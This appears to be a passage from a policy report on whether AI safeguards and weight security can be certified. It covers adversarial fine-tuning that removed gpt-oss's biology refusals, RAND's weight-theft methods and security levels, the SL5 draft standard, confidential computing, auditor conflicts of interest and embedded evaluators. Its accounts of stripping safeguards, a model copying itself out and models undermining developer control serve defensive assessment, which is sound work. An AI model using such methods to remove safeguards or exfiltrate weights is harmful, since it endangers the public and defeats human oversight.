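The biology results show why a test of the released model is not enough. The released model always refused questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored about 0% on them. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training data for this skill.

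Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 with a browser.

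The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Several other ways of improving performance each added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level competition problem to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

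OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the model. The results support a more useful claim than most durability tests do, because a buyer can see how far the altered model was from the danger level. If a model is far below that level and months of expert effort raise its score by only a few points, a method the testers overlooked could bring it to that level only if it worked much better than everything they tried.

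However, each simulated attack shows only that the model can do at least as much as that attack brought out, and someone else may get more out of it. Strictly, then, simulated tampering doesn't give an upper bound on what an attacker could extract, although Tse and colleagues describe it as a way to tighten such bounds. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) raises the same problem with tests of models without safeguards, which can only approximate the worst case because nobody knows whether the testers have brought out everything the model can do.

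Wallace and colleagues give reasons they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software. They used simple tools, and they did not give the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of their tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. They also tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss instead of the exact file that OpenAI released, a substitution that a certification scheme could not accept.

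Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm either. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little to what attackers already had. But that finding only measures gpt-oss against existing models. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last, a series of acceptable releases can end well above the danger level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk too, which for a certificate means setting a fixed threshold.

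A fixed threshold has to correspond to real harm, but there is little evidence for such a link. A laboratory can't tell from a multiple-choice score how much a novice could achieve with the model, so an authority would have to justify the passing mark separately. Tse and colleagues add that the acceptable level depends on how well a society can defend itself, so two governments could set different limits for the same model.

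The most capable open-weight models may also be too capable to pass. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the gap in biology is similar, leading open-weight models have probably passed the "High" level by now. A certificate would then suit smaller or specialised models, while governments would use the test on leading models mainly to learn what risks those models pose.

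### What developers test now

Few developers have published anything like OpenAI's study. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for measuring a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed, also found no public sign that developers were doing such tests comprehensively.

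Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They proposed evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. They also checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four of these practices. One family met all four, and most met none.

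A certification scheme would therefore have little existing practice to build on. One sign of progress is the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026, which treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. But the framework doesn't bind other developers, and it lets each developer choose its own attacks and passing mark.

### What an honest certificate could say

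Qi and colleagues suggest burglary safe ratings as a model for a limited claim of tamper resistance. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools.

A certificate for a model's safeguards could follow the same form. With invented numbers, it might read:

> The laboratory tested the model file identified by the hash below. It made 360 attempts to restore hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning, using the methods, software and data listed in the annex and up to $10,000 of computing per attempt. Two specialists then spent 30 days on attacks of their own design. The laboratory excluded tampered copies that lost more than 10% of the model's general ability. Among the rest, the highest score on the hazard test was 31%, below the limit of 40%. The laboratory did not test other kinds of tampering. An untested method may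 succeed at lower cost.

Each part addresses a failure described above. The hash prevents the developer from submitting one version and releasing another. The highest score replaces the average. The annex lets a second laboratory repeat the 360 attempts, though not the specialists' work. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers report how uncertain they are about a safeguard's durability, and the last two sentences state that uncertainty plainly.

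The laboratory could not honestly write that removing the safeguard costs at least $10,000, or call the model "tamper-resistant" without stating the conditions. It also could not use the 360 failures to estimate attackers' success rate, because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

Such a certificate also offers little for open weights. Fifteen minutes of resistance is valuable in a bank safe because an alarm can bring the police before the burglar finishes, but nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home. The stated budget would discourage people who can't spend that much, but only until someone else spends it and shares the modified model.

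## Could protection against weight theft be certified?

An alarm is more useful in a data centre, where guards can stop an intruder and administrators can cut off a suspicious connection before the weights leave the developer's own servers. A defence that only slows a thief down may therefore be enough. A certifier assessing the custody claim, that outsiders and unauthorised insiders cannot obtain the weights, could count that delay as protection.

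The custody claim is also closer to what existing schemes certify. The developer decides where it keeps the weights, so an evaluator can draw a boundary around them and list every door, cable and user account that crosses it. The evaluator can also inspect many of the defences, for example by checking whether one employee acting alone could export the weights.

But the boundary has to enclose every copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public online service, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. If a copy in any of these settings is less secure, a thief can take that one instead. A certificate for one well-guarded data centre could therefore be accurate but misleading, as the IBM 4758's was.

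### RAND's five levels

The same RAND report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and on records of real attacks. Some of the methods are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that the company has not updated. Others include bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment, and armed break-in. Two of the 38 methods don't involve the stored file. In distillation, for instance, an attacker sends the model many requests and trains a new model to imitate its answers. A custody certificate would have to cover distillation or openly exclude it.

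The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminal groups and insiders but feasible for state agencies. A company that prepared only for the attackers it normally faces would have little reason to defend against those eight.

RAND then defined a security level for each class of attacker and listed controls a company would need at that level. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

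| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, encryption keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
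| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels combine a checklist, as in FIPS 140-3, with a rated attacker, as in Common Criteria. RAND relied on expert judgement to decide which controls would stop which attackers. It did not test those judgements by attacking companies that had the controls, and it describes the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a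 top-priority state operation. An evaluator could therefore certify much more confidently that a company has the SL4 controls than that those controls would stop a state agency.

The number of attempts also matters. RAND's feasibility ratings are for a single operation. If each operation against a company has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A certificate that a company can withstand state agencies should therefore specify whether it covers one attempt or a campaign lasting years.

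An evaluator also cannot simply reuse the Common Criteria score for attack potential, because it includes the work of finding a weakness. RAND gives the example of a method for taking control of the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. The attacker that matters most is an intelligence agency that already has such a method and can reuse it at little extra cost. The attack would still get a high score for effort.

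### A draft standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began turning RAND's highest security level into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with security staff from AI developers, governments and data-centre companies. Its assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

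The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for organisations. An overlay keeps NIST's text, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves for each organisation, and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on encrypting data in transit lets an organisation choose to prevent eavesdropping, detect alterations or both, and the overlay requires both. It adds that any network link between two sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher.

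The draft treats 43 controls this way, in 10 families ranging from staff vetting to the supply chain. This format suits certification because many assessors already know SP 800-53. NIST is also preparing its own overlays for AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and set a February 2026 deadline for comments on an outline.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard covers only measures that a company has to begin years in advance, such as those for the building and for the design of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models. Systems with access to protected models must be in windowless rooms with radio shielding, which people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must cut the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The accelerators' security features have to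 be in the design before manufacture, so a developer must persuade the chipmaker early.

An evaluator could verify some of these requirements directly, by measuring the shielding or by timing the guards' response to an alarm. Others would be much harder to certify, such as the draft's requirement that companies screen all incoming data for material designed to subvert their AI models. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a certificate could confirm that a company screens its data but not that the screening would stop such attackers.

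### Questions the draft leaves open

It is unclear whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough for the encryption devices, since a device that passes a fixed list of tests could still fail against a billion-dollar operation. The US National Security Agency certifies devices to a higher standard, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Using two devices in series is a sensible way to protect against a flaw in one, but the draft defines "different suppliers" by who makes the encryption device, so both devices could contain the same faulty chip. EUCLEAK, the flaw in Infineon's library, affected products from several companies in this way.

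Another question is who should approve the buildings. The draft borrows its construction rules from US standards for rooms that hold highly classified information, but the company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification would not be certification in the sense used for cryptographic modules.

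Staff vetting raises a similar problem, because an evaluator can confirm that a company carried out its checks but not that it hired no spies. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The company must recheck them every 13 months. But a private employer can only use sources it may lawfully consult, and the draft accepts that such vetting may be inadequate against a foreign intelligence service.

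The draft also contains no measures specifically against an AI model that tries to copy itself out, although the draft lists this as a threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to help against much of that threat.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

The idea in the draft best suited to certification may be a physical limit on outgoing data. Systems that work directly with the weights would be in a separate part of the network called a Weight Enclave. Hardware at its edge would cap how much data could leave per second, regardless of what the software inside did.

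The limit works because weights are so large. Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to send all of them at different connection speeds.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 259 days |

Even the slowest of these connections can carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, so many researchers could still use the model. A thief might halve the time to 130 days by storing each number less precisely, but the company would still have a long time to notice.

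When hardware limits a connection's speed, a laboratory can measure that speed and calculate the shortest time a theft over the connection would take. A failed attack on a safeguard gives no such firm minimum. An attacker with better software would still have to send the same data through the same connection. However, the limit doesn't protect against someone who carries out a storage drive, and the draft itself allows companies to move larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

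The draft leaves the limit to each company, which should base it on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Two companies could both comply and have very different levels of protection, so a certificate would have to state the limit. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Training one model across several sites might become impractical, because the sites would have to exchange far more data than the limit allows.

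Certification would leave a larger gap for models sold to the public. The SL5 network is not allowed any outside connections, so a model that serves customers over the internet would have to run somewhere else. Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a developer whose most valuable models mainly do AI research inside the company. The certificate could cover every copy of such a model. If the company also sold access to it, the copies on its public servers would be outside the certified boundary and easier to steal. RAND judged in 2024 that no combination of off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

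### A certified module can guard the key

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a cryptographic module in the form of a dedicated device, like the tax office's signing card. Companies can already buy certified ones. A developer could use an HSM to protect weights in four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the file of weights with a key.
2. The HSM encrypts that key with a second key, which never leaves the device.
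3. When a server needs to run the model, it proves its identity to the HSM. The HSM decrypts the first key and releases it to the server.
4. The server decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its accelerators.

The HSM strongly protects weights in storage. A thief who copies the encrypted file or steals a disk cannot use the weights without the key. But after the third step, the weights are unencrypted in memory and the HSM no longer protects them. Someone who has taken control of the server may be able to copy them. The HSM's certificate would still be accurate, because it covers only the keys inside the device.

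Running the whole model inside the HSM would solve this, but HSMs are far too small. A large model takes trillions of calculations to run. If each accelerator had 200 gigabytes of memory, a single copy of the 2.8-terabyte model would need at least 14 accelerators constantly exchanging intermediate results, and a busy service runs many copies.

RAND therefore recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface designed for machine learning. Such a device could accept a request and return the model's answer, but have no command for exporting the weights. It would handle the weights much as a cryptographic module handles a key, and an evaluator could examine the device in a similar way.

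### Confidential computing

The closest technology on the market is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in a protected area of memory that even the computer's operating system and administrators cannot read. RAND lists it among the SL4 controls. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, though RAND did not consider it ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

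The design that the SL5 draft calls for depends on a check called remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it records what it loads. It then signs this record with its identity key and sends it to the computer that controls access to the weights. If the record shows a genuine accelerator with approved software, that computer sends the accelerator the key that decrypts the weights. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from accessing its memory, decrypts the weights, and encrypts its results before passing them to the server. Because one model runs on many accelerators, they must also check each other's identity and encrypt the data they exchange.

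Attestation establishes which chip and software are running, but not that the software is free of flaws. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that current products cannot stop an attacker from getting data out by combining operations that are each permitted. They describe two possible remedies, one from a 2024 research design and one that restricts what programs may run, but leave open whether either would be practical for training and running large models.

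Products on sale also fall short of the draft's requirements in other ways. For instance, the draft would require the accelerator itself to isolate memory and check code, but Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the server's main processor for both. The weights are then safe only if both chips, which often come from different manufacturers, are secure.

Manufacturers mostly don't promise protection against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial threat models exclude it, whereas their draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the accelerator's memory and computing cores. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protected areas of current server processors from Intel and AMD. A certificate based on the manufacturers' present claims would have to assume that nobody tampers with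 the hardware. That assumption may be reasonable in a developer's own guarded building, but it is much less reasonable in a rented data centre or on a customer's premises, and it excludes attacks by a dishonest technician.

Certification of these chips for protecting weights is at an early stage. The SL5 draft specifies a FIPS level for network encryption devices but no certificate for accelerators. It would instead have each company test a sample before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the server cannot read the protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A laboratory could run those tests once on behalf of every buyer.

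Existing schemes could certify protection against weight theft, but much would depend on which parts of the hardware the certificate covers. A manufacturer could seek a FIPS 140-3 certificate for only the part of the accelerator that stores keys. That would be useful, but it would not cover the memory that holds the weights. Under Common Criteria, buyers could write a protection profile that includes the memory and lists attackers with physical access as a threat. Few products might pass at first, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

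### What developers claim, and who has checked

A developer can't publish a full account of its defences because, as RAND accepts, companies have information about their threats and security that they could not responsibly share. This is a good argument for certification, since an evaluator can examine confidential details and publish only the result. RAND also found in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies promised security in proportion to a model's risk but did not yet include concrete plans.

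No developer appears close to SL5, the top level. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated statement of its aims, current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5, and on the present course they will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The group exists to close this gap, so it has an interest in stressing it. But it also has unusually good access, since senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. RAND also concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

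In October 2026, Anthropic made a more specific claim when it said that a break-in to its business systems had not reached source code, customers' conversations or model weights. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, describes how Cathedral, a security company only months old, used AI agents to exploit flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. By Cathedral's account, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems.

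*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. If so, Anthropic's software held up better than the supplier's. Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company ended the access the same day. It is unclear how much the monitoring missed.

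No independent party has established what happened. Chowdhary notes that Cathedral's report was still a draft. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Because of that restraint, the fact that Cathedral did not reach the weights is only weak evidence that a thief couldn't. A thief who wanted them would have had no reason to stop at the personnel files. So far, the public has only Anthropic's claim that the weights were out of reach.

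The intrusion also shows how hard it is to decide what a custody certificate should cover. A certificate limited to the systems that hold the weights would leave out sales and personnel software. But a foreign agency could use salary records and private messages to choose which employee to bribe or impersonate, and RAND's 38 methods include both bribery and social engineering. RAND's SL3 controls require suppliers' security to be in keeping with the company's own, so a certificate at that level would have to cover the personnel software too.

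## Who would test the models, and who would check the testers?

An outside laboratory could check whether a developer's weights are protected from theft, or whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning. But its verdict means little unless it has a reason to look hard for faults. In cryptographic certification, the company that made the product chooses the laboratory and pays it.

### The customer is the company under test

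Governments once did this work themselves. Under the Orange Book, an American standard that preceded the Common Criteria, engineers at a branch of the National Security Agency examined each product. According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* (2009), this often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. Governments brought in commercial laboratories to evaluate more products at lower cost.

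The drawback is a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer benefits from using a laboratory that asks few questions and finishes quickly. Murdoch and colleagues report that stricter laboratories complained of losing business.

Accreditation and government review of each report help to prevent a race to the bottom, and the authorities can withdraw a laboratory's licence. But in 2009 Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many flaws were later found in products it had evaluated, and in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none. Ross Anderson co-wrote both papers, so the second is more an update than an independent confirmation. A laboratory may have lost its licence since then.

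An authority that licenses laboratories has a motive to be lenient with them, because disowning one casts doubt on everything it has approved. Anderson and Fuloria give an example from the late 1990s, when European governments were negotiating a standard for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours. Britain and Germany considered the French proposals insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then object only by challenging a laboratory it had licensed itself, and it let the proposal through.

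The lack of withdrawn licences is still ambiguous evidence. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the UK's Common Criteria scheme, argued that withdrawal is a last resort and that the lack of withdrawals could equally show that milder measures work. It would also be unfair to punish a laboratory for missing a kind of attack that nobody had published, as with EUCLEAK. Passing a product that plainly fails the written requirements is harder to excuse.

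### The PIN entry devices

British shops take card payments on PIN entry devices, small terminals that read the customer's card and PIN. In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson tested two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they had bought online for under $20 each.

Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation. Visa required that defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per device, or that planting a PIN-stealing bug cost that much, take more than ten hours or be detected. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile used by APACS, the British banks' trade association. This profile required the device to detect an added PIN tap with high probability or to respond to it automatically. (Anderson and Fuloria later attributed the $25,000 figure to the profile, but the 2008 report,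 which cites both documents, attributes it to Visa.)

The researchers captured card details and PINs from both models with little more than a paper clip, a needle and some wire. With practice, the attack took minutes. They repeated it for the BBC on a terminal in a London shop, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they used, and the tamper detection did not react. The devices protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well but not the customer's details, which were enough to make a copy of the card that worked in some cash machines.

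Drimer and colleagues asked the organisations involved who had made the mistake. APACS denied there had been one. It said tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and few cases had occurred, and it left the devices in use. According to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico. APACS also kept the evaluation report secret and refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it.

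GCHQ replied that the Ingenico had been evaluated but never certified. For a certified product, a government body would have checked the security target and the testing, and the report would have been public. No government body had been involved with the Ingenico. APACS had itself approved the device, based on the secret report. GCHQ said it would object if someone falsely called a device "Common Criteria certified", but not if they called it "Common Criteria evaluated", a difference few shopkeepers or cardholders could have known.

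As a result, nobody could discipline the laboratory. APACS said that this was up to the authority that had licensed it but would not name that authority, so the researchers had nowhere to complain.

Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact device could have met the requirements, so the laboratory may have had an impossible task. A laboratory in that position can either fail every product or read the requirements loosely, and its paying customers will prefer the loose reading. An AI scheme that asked laboratories to confirm that a safeguard "cannot be removed" would put them in the same position.

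The people who relied on the devices also had no say in the testing. Banks approved the devices and shops bought them, but cardholders often had to bear the losses, because banks treated the use of the correct PIN as a sign that the cardholder had been careless or fraudulent. Anderson and Fuloria expect certification to work better for industrial control systems, whose buyers are powerful companies that bear the losses from any failure themselves. AI models are closer to the card terminals, because if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the model's customers.

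Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders to find vulnerabilities that laboratories miss. Anyone who found one in a device the public has to rely on would receive $10,000 if the device was evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 if it was evaluated at EAL4. This would suit open-weight models in one respect, since anyone can download and test them. But the scheme would pay people to develop methods of removing safeguards, and it would have to keep those methods confidential. Judging by the published tests of safeguards so far, it would also have to pay out often.

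### AI Assurance Levels

AI developers already invite outsiders to test their models, usually under private contracts with varying terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
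| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of training data and logs, internal decisions, staff across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any system or decision they choose | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
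| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure, and sites inspected at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Like the EALs of Common Criteria, these levels measure how thoroughly a company was examined, not how well it did. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels differ mainly in how far the auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, they take most of its statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves but still assume that the company is not deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

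They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. If large investments began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

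A custody certificate would need at least AAL-2, because an AAL-1 audit focuses on one AI system and reveals little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may protect its public service well while leaving its stored weights exposed, and an AAL-1 auditor could easily miss this.

They also address auditors' conflict of interest. An auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that is not enough, because the auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist auditor would find it hard to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading AI developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay.

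Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The new body could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be an improvement only if it used that power more readily than the Common Criteria authorities did in the years that Anderson and Fuloria describe. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would gain work from such a system.

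### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit, had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

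METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest in cryptographic testing, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

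METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

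METR also used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This shows that the evaluators are willing to contradict the company, but readers have no way to check who is right.

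OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The protocols also cover disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

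Both pilots are fairly narrow in scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

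Critics find both companies' arrangements too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has given them less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank supervisors therefore fails, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

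Certifying tamper resistance would require different work from most of this. Apollo Research and Transluce study how models behave, not whether someone could steal the weights or remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. A closer precedent is a three-week exercise in 2026 in which a METR staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

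The largest difference from cryptographic certification is that no authority reads the evaluator's full report and takes responsibility for the verdict. Smart-card evaluators also keep their detailed reports confidential, but a government body reads them before it certifies the card. In Anthropic's case, METR sees the evidence and the public sees what is left after redaction. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to an oversight body at AAL-3. A certification scheme could in principle do the same for a much simpler audit.

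### Keeping the weights and the test data safe

A laboratory that tests a closed model's safeguards against fine-tuning needs access to the weights. If the developer sends it a copy, the weights could be stolen from either organization. The test could therefore weaken the custody claim, which would then depend on the laboratory's security as well as the developer's.

The laboratory must also guard any hazardous texts it has collected for its tests and any dangerous model that a successful attack produces. Even the questions and answer keys for a biology test may be unsafe to publish. The laboratory must keep them from the developer too, which could otherwise train its next model to pass.

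The testing laboratory would have to bring its secrets to the developer's premises if the test took place there, while the developer would have to send its weights if the test took place at the laboratory. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" studies confidential documents in an isolated environment. They also describe trials by Anthropic and AISI of software that uses confidential computing to keep each side's data hidden from the other. So far, these trials have covered only small systems not in commercial use, and fine-tuning a leading model in this way would be a much larger job.

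A government laboratory could also test the models, particularly for biology and nuclear weapons, where the state may already hold the hazardous data. The laboratory would still need the developer's weights, which some developers would hesitate to give to a government.

The problem is milder for open-weight models. The developer intends to publish the weights anyway, so a leak during testing would mostly spoil the launch. But if a model fails and the developer decides not to release it, the laboratory's copy has to be as secure as the original.

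### How few testers there are

Testing a safeguard requires someone who can fine-tune large models and knows the hazardous subject well enough to recognise a dangerous answer, and few people can do both. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts hold shares in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would bar shareholders only from leading audits of companies whose shares they hold, and would let former employees of AI companies work on limited technical tasks.

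A rough estimate of the testers needed can start from the hypothetical certificate in the discussion of testing, in which two specialists attacked a model for 30 days, or 60 working days in total. RAND's review of open-weight testing covered 37 model families released over 16 months, or about 28 a year. Testing one model from each family would take 28 × 60 = 1,680 working days a year, the work of about eight full-time specialists. Testing biology, chemistry and hacking separately would take 23. That is not many people for a whole industry, but it is roughly four times as many as METR has placed at Anthropic, and the estimate includes no one to repeat the tests or attack closed models.

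The scarcity of testers also weakens their independence. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect the assessment of both. Developers may worry that a shared auditor will pass secrets between competitors. If only a few laboratories could do the testing, an authority would be even more reluctant to close one.

### How much access is enough

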